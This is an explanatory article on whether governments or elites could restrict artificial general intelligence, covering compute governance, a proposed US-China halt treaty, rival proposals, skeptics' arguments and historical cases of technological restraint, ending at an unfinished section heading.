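# Whether governments or elites could restrict artificial general intelligence

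## What it takes to build AGI and what restricting it would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build one, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that it may already have done so. Their method requires tens of thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies and countries have enough chips, electricity, money and staff. This scarcity raises the question of whether governments, or a small group of firms, could stop AGI development, limit it to a few projects or decide who may use the result.

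### What people mean by AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in what they measure. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it by cognitive ability and sets the threshold at the level of a well-educated adult. The paper divides intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Even a full score would not show that a system could take over a profession, because the test leaves out specialized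 know-how.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold for AGI. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes them, a "Competent" system performs at the level of the median skilled adult across most tasks, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms every human. The highest level is close to what most writers call superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every domain. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, finds that AGI and superintelligence have lately been conflated in public debate, although generality and level of ability are separate. The first large language models, for example, were general but barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic.

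In US federal documents, "super intelligence" can now cover quite ordinary software. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term keeps the old legal definition for the time being.

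Whether AGI already exists depends on the definition. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", though he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to press coverage quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a specialized layer of software around the model, and 62.7 percent with the benchmark's neutral software. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the benchmark's organizers do not consider even a perfect score proof of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of definitions and shows that whether such a claim holds depends on which family one picks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via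 Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects humans as the standard for general intelligence, arguing that human cognition is not general either.

We can discuss restriction without settling any of this. A government can ban training runs above a certain size, sales of certain chips or the use of a particular model, but it can't ban "AGI" as such. A regulator can recognize all three whether or not the resulting system counts as AGI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore focuses on "catastrophically dangerous" systems, including any model that could substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor.

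The definition affects timing, because anyone who agrees with Brockman has to give up on preventing AGI and can ask only about its users and successors. The technical route to AGI matters more than the definition. Joscha Bach, an early proponent of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power. If someone built such a system, the scarcity of chips would restrain very few people.

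### The inputs, and which of them people can copy

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people as the inputs to AI development. Computing power, or "compute", requires chips and electricity. Developers spend a great deal of money on all these inputs.

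The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and a training threshold is a size above which a rule applies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). It required American companies to notify the government of training runs above that size and to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had crossed this threshold by early 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

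Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, named after an AI chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Ten thousand newer chips, each with two and a half times an H100's computing power, count as 25,000 H100-equivalents. The measure is rough because training also depends on memory and on how fast the chips exchange data.

One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster of 20,000 would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days at full theoretical speed, or nearly five months at 40 percent of that speed. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size announced by Amazon would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking. Building data centers and obtaining power for them takes permits and, for the largest sites, billions of dollars.

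So far, developers have increased training compute in large part by spending more. From 2010 to 2023, the compute used in notable training runs doubled about every six months, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Over two years, then, training compute grew about sixteenfold and a dollar bought about twice as much computing power, so developers had to spend about eight times as much. In the short run, though, chip supply limits how much extra spending can help. Sastry and colleagues observed that even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large chip orders, because chip factories cannot expand quickly.

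Published data and methods are hard to restrict because anyone can copy them at almost no cost and the original owner cannot take them back. A 2017 paper gave the whole field the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A company can keep its data and methods secret for a while, but thieves and departing employees can take them. Better methods also raise algorithmic efficiency, so developers need less compute to reach a given capability. If efficiency triples in a year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train can be matched a year later with about a third of that, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would not cover the new model.

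Skilled engineers cannot be copied, but they can change jobs and countries, and civil liberties limit how far a government may track or confine them. Barnett notes that still fairly few researchers can advance the frontier. But if an AI system could do their work, its owner could run as many copies of it as the available chips allowed.

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs and the finished model on four properties. One is "excludability", meaning how easily an owner can keep others from using something.

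| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgments from early 2024, not measurements, but they explain why nearly every proposal to restrict AGI starts with chips. Compute is the only row rated high in every column.

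### Training, inference and weights

Training creates a model, and running it afterwards is called inference. During training, a cluster passes huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions improve. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it.

Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett estimates that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and that a single cluster of only a few can then run the model. Two years earlier, Sastry and colleagues thought running one might take a few dozen. On either estimate, someone with a copy of the weights could run the model on a tiny fraction of the chips the developer needed to train it.

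That comparison is for one copy of a model, but serving millions of users requires many copies running at once, and inference as a whole takes more computing power than training. Amazon's cloud division estimated that inference made up 90 percent of its AI workload, and Google estimated that it used 60 percent of the company's machine learning energy between 2019 and 2021. Both estimates predate the boom in chatbots. A government that controlled only large data centers could therefore limit mass use of a model quite well but still miss a small group running a stolen copy.

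Such a copy can fit on an ordinary portable drive, since the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or publish them for anyone to download and run, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI has done with its Kimi models. Models published this way are called "open-weight".

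Companies are publishing research on distributed training, in which chips at separate sites train one model together. If this works for frontier models, a developer could spread a large training run across clusters that are each too small for anyone to monitor.

### Halting, confining and rationing

A restriction on AGI can take three forms. A halt stops everyone from developing AGI beyond some point, typically by setting a training threshold that no one may exceed. Confinement lets development continue, but only in one or a few approved projects. Limits on access govern who may use a finished system, and for what. These restrictions can be imposed separately or together. For example, a single approved project could sell its model worldwide, or a dozen competing companies could each reserve their best models for governments.

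Governments have the widest range of tools. They can pass laws, license large training runs and impose export controls, which require a government license to send goods, software or technology abroad. In October 2022 the United States used such controls to cut Chinese organizations off from the chips most relevant to AI. Cutting off chips limits both training and use, since a country without them can't train large models or run many copies of them. A lasting halt between rival states also needs verification, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

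Companies in the chip trade hold some of the leverage. Nvidia designs most data-center AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC relies on. These companies could refuse buyers, or design chips that connect only in small groups. This gives influence to some middle powers, countries with substantial economies but no frontier developer to match those of the United States or China.

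Cloud companies can restrict AI development because most of it runs on chips they rent out. Outside China, the main providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known as hyperscalers, which own very large numbers of data centers. A provider can check who its customers are, report unusually large computing jobs and cut off a customer's access.

Developers can also restrain themselves. OpenAI says in *Our principles* that it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 over safety concerns. Such decisions do not bind a company's competitors.

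Restricting the training of new models would not necessarily restrict access to existing ones. Suppose the United States and China agreed to halt all training above a threshold, and every country complied. Barnett's version of such a halt would leave existing models in use, because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. But suppose a company had published the weights of a dangerous model a month before the agreement. Thousands of people would have the file, and each could run it on a few chips, far too few to be detected by a system built to spot large training runs. The halt would have worked as intended, but anyone could still get the dangerous model.

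Keeping the file private would help less than one might expect. Barnett points out that ordinary training already spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saved checkpoints, and that nobody yet knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone. He concludes that preventing such a model from being trained is far easier than containing it afterwards. Sastry and colleagues similarly argue that regulating use alone would miss many small deployments, and that a single use could do disproportionate harm, for instance if someone obtained the design of a new pathogen and passed it on.

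The reverse case is familiar. OpenAI never released GPT-4's weights, and that did nothing to stop other companies from training models of similar ability.

### Four positions

Advocates of controlling AGI through chips hold that its inputs are scarce and traceable enough for governments to restrict it if they choose to. Skeptics reply that people would get around any restriction with copied weights, better methods and hidden chips, or that states would lose the will to enforce it. Supporters of centralization want to confine development to one project or a club of states, so that nobody has to race to build AGI. Opponents consider restriction the greater danger, because whoever controlled the permitted systems would have power that no one else could check.

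People can hold more than one of these views. Barnett believes governments could still impose a halt if they act soon, but he lists fifteen developments that would make one harder or impossible, including chip smuggling, cheaper training and lobbying by AI companies. Sastry and colleagues describe how governments could use compute to govern AI, but warn that doing so carelessly could invade privacy and concentrate power.

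## The case that scarce chips make AGI controllable

Anyone can copy a file, but chips have to be manufactured, and very few companies can make the ones used for AI. The standard statement of the argument is a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, which sets out how governments could use this difference. Five of its nineteen authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation. The paper does not call for a halt to AI development, and its authors disagree about which controls would be desirable. Other researchers have since designed halts that depend on controlling chips.

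### Four properties of compute

The first property in the paper is detectability. A cluster for frontier training can fill a building the size of several football fields and use as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. A team developing a better training method needs no such building. An owner could still hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding the building also doesn't reveal which models run there, so a regulator would need reports from the owner.

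Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A cloud company can cut off even a hacker once it notices the intrusion. Chips are also what economists call "rival" goods, because computing power that one company is using is unavailable to anyone else, whereas any number of people can apply a published method at once.

Governments can quantify compute because inspectors can count chips, and each type of chip has a measurable speed and memory. A government can use those figures to work out how large a training run a cluster could complete. Researchers' skill is much harder to measure. Citation counts, for instance, favor older researchers and certain fields.

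Because only a few companies supply advanced chips and the machines that make them, a government can restrict access by acting on those companies instead of thousands. ASML's machines for printing the finest chip patterns took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access to them can't quickly build its own. Data and methods come from too many places to have a similar bottleneck.

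Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could use these properties to keep an international register of AI chips, limit how many chips can connect to each other, or require several parties to consent before a risky training run can start. They recommend leaving small amounts of compute unregulated, but admit that this would miss some dangers, because a specialized model can be harmful even if it needed little compute.

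### A draft treaty for a halt

The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen treaty articles with a commentary on each. Its writers, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fear that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Their treaty would delay superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely. They want development to stop before anyone builds AGI, because an AGI that could do AI research might quickly lead to superintelligence.

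The United States and China would lead the coalition, because neither could delay AGI for long by acting alone. The paper estimates that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two governments would form an Executive Council, where each would have a veto, and a technical body under it would manage the detailed rules.

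Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. Many of those models have published weights, and the proposal acknowledges that nobody can stop people from using them.

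The proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is very low. President Biden's order, which did not ban anything, set its threshold a hundred times higher. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. They prefer a low limit because nobody can predict the size at which a model becomes dangerous, and better methods will get more out of the same compute. They describe their figures as best guesses.

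The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The limit follows from the training thresholds. The draft assumes that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, which gives the times in the table below. The last column shows when governments would be monitoring clusters of each size.

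| Chips in the cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | None |

Someone with 16 unregistered chips could therefore reach the lower threshold in a week, but would have to run them without interruption for two years to reach the forbidden one. The timetable comes from an appendix and is slower than the one in the treaty text, which gives members 120 days to register and gather every cluster above the limit. Most AI chips are in a small number of large facilities, so most would be monitored within the first days. The authors expect clusters below about 100 chips to be difficult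 to find.

The chips could be gathered without being confiscated. A large data center could stay where it is, under the same owner, but admit inspectors and install tamper-proof cameras. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Inspectors would then have to tell permitted inference from forbidden training. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data center with slow cables could run existing models but not train large new ones. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

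Inspectors would track new chips from the factory until they were installed at a declared site. Members could easily buy chips from each other, but they would need the whole Council's consent to buy chipmaking machines, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy either chips or machines, which would give them a reason to join.

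### Why the draft restricts research

The draft treaty restricts research because rising algorithmic efficiency would otherwise undo its limits on compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, too little even to require approval under the treaty. Eventually a consumer computer would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

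Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size could defeat the inspectors with hardly any warning. The proposal would also cover routes to AGI outside deep learning, the family of methods behind today's models, because these might need very few chips.

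Members would therefore restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose models, distributed training, and better AI chips and chip manufacturing. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars, would still be allowed. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some former AI companies. The authors estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development, so they think governments could track a large share of the key people.

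This part of the draft is weakest against small research groups, the case that matters most. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to notice a large secret project, but they grant that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on an alternative to deep learning. Such a group wouldn't need the chips that inspectors count or the big companies that auditors visit.

The law would be contentious too. The paper's main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private person had worked it out. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates free speech. It might have done so in 1979, when a magazine planned to publish an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

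### Inspection, force and withdrawal

A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. The Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and at the start its only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, where the other would most want to look. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence service and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

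Members would first respond to a violator with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, the draft would let them sabotage computers, seize chips and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. Members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack of this kind as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

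A country could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines. The authors acknowledge that withdrawal can go badly, as when North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. The United States or China would be far harder to coerce, since an attack on either could start a war between nuclear powers. As a possible safeguard, the authors mention switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, but they leave these out of the draft.

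### How it would start, and what it would cost

Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign the treaty, so they outline gradual steps toward it. The two countries would first begin tracking chips and issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. They would then open secure lines between senior officials and warn each other of large training runs. Next, they would negotiate binding limits and test the inspection methods before signing the treaty. Scher and colleagues present this as one possible path, not a recommendation.

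They acknowledge that under these restrictions the world would go without whatever benefits more capable AI could bring, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would bear losses. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but think an unrestricted race would be worse because it could leave superintelligence under the control of one to ten people.

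The proposed treaty would let members keep their existing chips so that people could go on using the AI they have. This carries its own risk, because a country that openly broke the treaty would already have the hardware it needed. If members instead destroyed their chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

They could make that choice only because they considered the existing models fairly harmless. In August 2025 they saw no obvious sign that those models could do enough AI research to bring superintelligence much closer. They call it more difficult, and perhaps impossible, to check what people are using a model for as well as what they are training, but inspectors would have to do both if a model could do that much research. They made this judgment about a year before GPT-6 Astra, so anyone who wanted to use the draft now would have to reassess the models.

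### Higher limits and blunter ones

The physicist Anthony Aguirre also wants to prevent AGI and superintelligence, but he would permit far larger models. In his *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the chapter "How to not build AGI" proposes capping the total compute used to produce any model's output at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI researchers' limit. It would also cap a system's running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the theoretical peak of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report models from 10^25 FLOP upward.

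Aguirre expects these limits to prevent runaway superintelligence, but he concedes that preventing AGI would probably require a much lower limit on compute. For AGI he relies mainly on liability. If a system combined high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, its developers would be liable for the harm it did even if they had not been careless, and in some cases individuals could face criminal charges. A system that lacked one of these qualities, such as a self-driving car or a brilliant general adviser that cannot act by itself, could qualify for ordinary liability, under which a victim must show fault. Aguirre hopes that this difference in liability would lead companies to build these safer systems, which he calls "Tool AI". Licensing would follow once regulators were ready.

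Keep the Future Human proposes building much of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could check its own location, connect only to chips on an approved list, and stop after a licensed amount of computation until the regulator renewed its permission. Modern phones already use comparable security features, and Aguirre believes the relevant AI chips have the hardware for a first version.

The MIRI researchers are less optimistic about the technology. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate 35 measures by how ready they are. Fifteen face no technical obstacle, among them tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers. Eight, including controls built into chips, get the lowest grade because no working prototype exists. In the treaty paper, Scher and colleagues expect robust chip controls to take another two to five years,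 which is one reason they rely on inspectors. A government that wanted to act this year would also have to rely on inspectors.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on making AI chips, which they suggest might delay dangerous AI by decades if it came soon enough, even without limits on research. Only a few dozen factories make the advanced chips, and a rival could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that they had shut down, without inspecting any data centers. A delay that long is hard to reconcile with the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that the same three researchers use in the treaty paper. After ten years of such gains, a chip would be almost 60,000 times as useful for training as it is today. Unless nearly all the existing chips had worn out by then, their owners could do a great deal with them.

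*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of tools for imposing a limit on compute. It mentions 10^25 FLOP as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, but would let an expert panel revise it. The panel could lower the ceiling whenever a new model matched an older one with less compute.

They would enforce it with chips that stop after a set number of operations, a global register of chips and their buyers, export controls, and production quotas. They compare this to taxation, in which employers withhold tax from wages before anyone can evade it and auditors look for evasion afterward. They took most of the tools from earlier work at MIRI, so their support adds little independent evidence that the tools would work. They also acknowledge that several of the hardware measures are not ready.

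| Proposal | Forbidden | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10^24 FLOP; more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites; research on better general-purpose training methods and AI chips | Existing models; small training runs; medium runs with approval; AI for specific applications |
| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | Systems above 10^27 FLOP in total or 10^20 FLOP a second | Smaller systems, with licenses and strict liability for the most dangerous |
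| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Training above an adjustable ceiling, for example 10^25 FLOP | Training below the ceiling |
| Chip moratorium (Barnett and colleagues) | Making new AI chips | Use of existing chips, unless governments add other limits |

Suppose a company wanted to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. The treaty and a Pause Button set at 10^25 FLOP would both forbid it. Under Aguirre's plan, the company would report the run and could go ahead if it obtained any license it needed and accepted the liability. A moratorium would not stop a company that already owned enough chips.

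### What the argument takes for granted

All of these proposals assume that AGI will keep requiring large numbers of specialized chips. Aguirre expects his limits to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and sees them partly as a way to gain time. The treaty would last longer if its restrictions on research held, but that would require the compute needed for AGI to fall much more slowly than it has so far.

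Chip production must also remain concentrated. Scher and colleagues note that China already has the beginnings of its own supply chain. If it could make advanced chips in quantity without foreign machines, refusing to sell it those machines would no longer restrain it. Governments would also have to find chips already sold, including smuggled ones, and recognize forbidden training. The controls would work only if no dangerous model were already in wide circulation.

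Above all, the United States and China would both have to want a halt, and keep wanting it until superintelligence could be made safe. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders who understood the danger would agree to one. But they foresee that leaders may one day suspect a rival of secretly building superintelligence, and would then have to decide whether to keep to the treaty or build it themselves.

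## The case that any restriction would leak or lapse

Skeptics doubt that a restriction on AGI would last, even if the United States and China agreed to one. They make four claims. People can copy the necessary knowledge freely. A single country or company can defeat the restriction by refusing to cooperate. The reward for refusing grows as AI becomes more capable. And if people can build a technology and profit from it, sooner or later someone will. Skeptics often treat these claims as one, but the evidence for them differs a great deal.

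### Copying, defection and reward

The claim that knowledge would leak has the best support. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) notes that many organizations have shared their complete code, data and training methods. But published methods only show how to build models like existing ones, and newcomers still need chips to use them. If AGI requires a discovery that nobody has made yet, a government could try to keep that discovery secret.

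*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes a stark version of the single-defector argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. He predicted that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, followed by weaker ones with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power. In his view, the leading companies would only postpone the disaster if they all held back. He allowed one exception, a complete halt to hardware and software progress everywhere on Earth. The MIRI researchers' draft treaty is an attempt at something close to that halt.

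The argument applies only to harm that one defector can cause alone. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from AI Impacts, which also published Grace's essay, contrasts AI with nuclear power. People who worry about nuclear waste consider two plants about twice as bad as one, so a rule that prevents nine plants out of ten prevents most of the harm. But if a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, stopping nine projects out of ten would achieve very little. A leaky restriction could still be useful against lesser dangers, such as fraud.

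The temptation to cheat would probably grow over time. A company that evades a training limit today gets a somewhat better product, but a state that evades one when AGI is a few months away might gain a lasting military advantage. Grace replies that the possible losses matter too. She imagines two players who each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. She then adds a chance that, if either player builds, a catastrophe takes ten units from both. The table shows one player's expected gain or loss.

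| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | I build alone | We both build | Only the other builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

With these payoffs, each player does better by building, whatever the other does, if the risk of catastrophe is below 45 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent, each does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back. Above 90 percent, a player should hold back even if the other builds. Grace made up the payoffs, so these thresholds are only illustrative, and a bigger prize would raise them.

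In practice, a leader's choice depends on how large they believe the risk is. The Indian Express reports that President Trump called the idea of a robot takeover a "hoax" in September 2026 and suggested that slowing down would help China, so the top row of the game would apply to him. With more players, it is more likely that at least one underestimates the danger.

### Nonproliferation and resilience

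Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many people or organizations can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licenses and bans on open-weight models. They consider such policies infeasible to enforce. Malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule. Rich companies and states can easily afford to train a model, so governments would need to cooperate to an unprecedented degree, and more developers would be able to train one as costs fell. Cheaper training would also make it less practical to monitor data centers, and governments would have to resort to increasingly harsh measures.

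A second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), argues that a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones. It asks supporters of controls to say in advance how far they would go, for example whether they would stop researchers from moving between countries. It estimates that controls can keep a dangerous capability out of general circulation for a few months at most.

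They also believe that nonproliferation would make society more fragile. If everyone used AI models from a few companies, attackers could exploit the same flaw in thousands of products, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that had relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared when someone leaked the weights of a powerful model or found a cheaper way to train one.

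Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage that AI could do, whoever has it. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, because a biological attacker needs much more than instructions. They could also help schools, hospitals and power companies use AI to find their own weaknesses before cyberattackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend promoting competition among AI developers, including through open-weight models, but cautiously, because it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

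Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology that will spread gradually and remain under human control, but they grant that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) starts instead from the belief that defenses will not always be sufficient against superintelligence, and concludes that governments need to be able to shut down dangerous AI projects everywhere. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about enforcement and still think governments have to try to restrict it.

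The estimate of a few months describes how quickly other developers match a leader. Under a worldwide halt, there would be no new models to match, and a violator would have to make each advance itself. Even a rich state could not train a frontier model if nobody would sell it the chips.

### The technological completion conjecture

Even perfect enforcement might fail in the long run if technology tends to arrive whatever governments do. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom states this idea precisely as the technological completion conjecture, which holds that "if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

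He reasons that research priorities affect the order in which capabilities arrive but not which ones eventually arrive. People may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. If governments banned AI research for fifty years but allowed neuroscience, mathematics and ordinary computing to continue, a small team with cheap equipment might be able to build AGI by the end of the ban.

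The conjecture sets no date, so it's compatible with a very long delay. It is also about obtaining capabilities, and Bostrom points out that people need not use the ones they obtain. He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even though other research continues. A permanent ban on AGI would require the second. Bostrom gives reasons to think this unlikely but doesn't claim to have proved it. History can't settle the question either, because a technology that people have avoided for a century could still appear in the next.

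Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, goes further. Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes its 2025 claim that AI agents able to replace human workers will "inevitably be created" because they will be so useful. Mechanize has a commercial interest in people believing this. Its best evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently, as Charles Hall and Paul Héroult did in 1886 with a way to smelt aluminum. If either man had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminum. But nobody was trying to stop them, so their example shows only that one inventor's restraint makes little difference.

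Drago rejects total determinism and argues that societies can develop some technologies ahead of others. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about AI's future are more about the philosophy of how technology changes than about the technology itself. But whether people have always built the technologies that looked profitable is a factual question that anyone can check.

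### What people have left unbuilt

*Paths Untaken* (Maas 2022, Verfassungsblog) lists dozens of technologies that governments, companies and inventors delayed or abandoned. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons known as "death dust", and Japan's shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. In a separate comment, Maas counts about 160 candidate cases, though he says that many need further study.

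Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because the weapons that armies built are much better known than the ones they canceled. People also tend to assume that a canceled technology could never have worked.

His list mixes very different causes, however. In England, investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Infighting among officials delayed India's nuclear weapons, and high costs helped end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. These cases refute the idea that economic forces alone decide what people build, but they don't show that a government can hold back a technology that everyone knows to be valuable.

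Grace looks for such cases. She says that from the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. AI Impacts has studied three more cases. One is geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that it would be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, and it might cost a thousandth of that. Yet opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented most experiments. The other two are nuclear power, which Italy banned outright, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which might have brought covid vaccines more than a month earlier.

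In these cases restraint depended on strong social norms and on regulators who had little reason to take risks, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but gives them little credit for approving something useful. Limits on use also slowed development. For example, companies built fewer nuclear plants, so they learned less about how to build them cheaply.

The main weakness of AI Impacts' evidence, as it acknowledges, is that the people who held back would not have received most of the benefits. No company could have charged the whole world for a cooler climate, but an AI company has much more to lose by waiting because it can charge its customers as soon as it has a better model.

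### Four cases

#### Nuclear weapons

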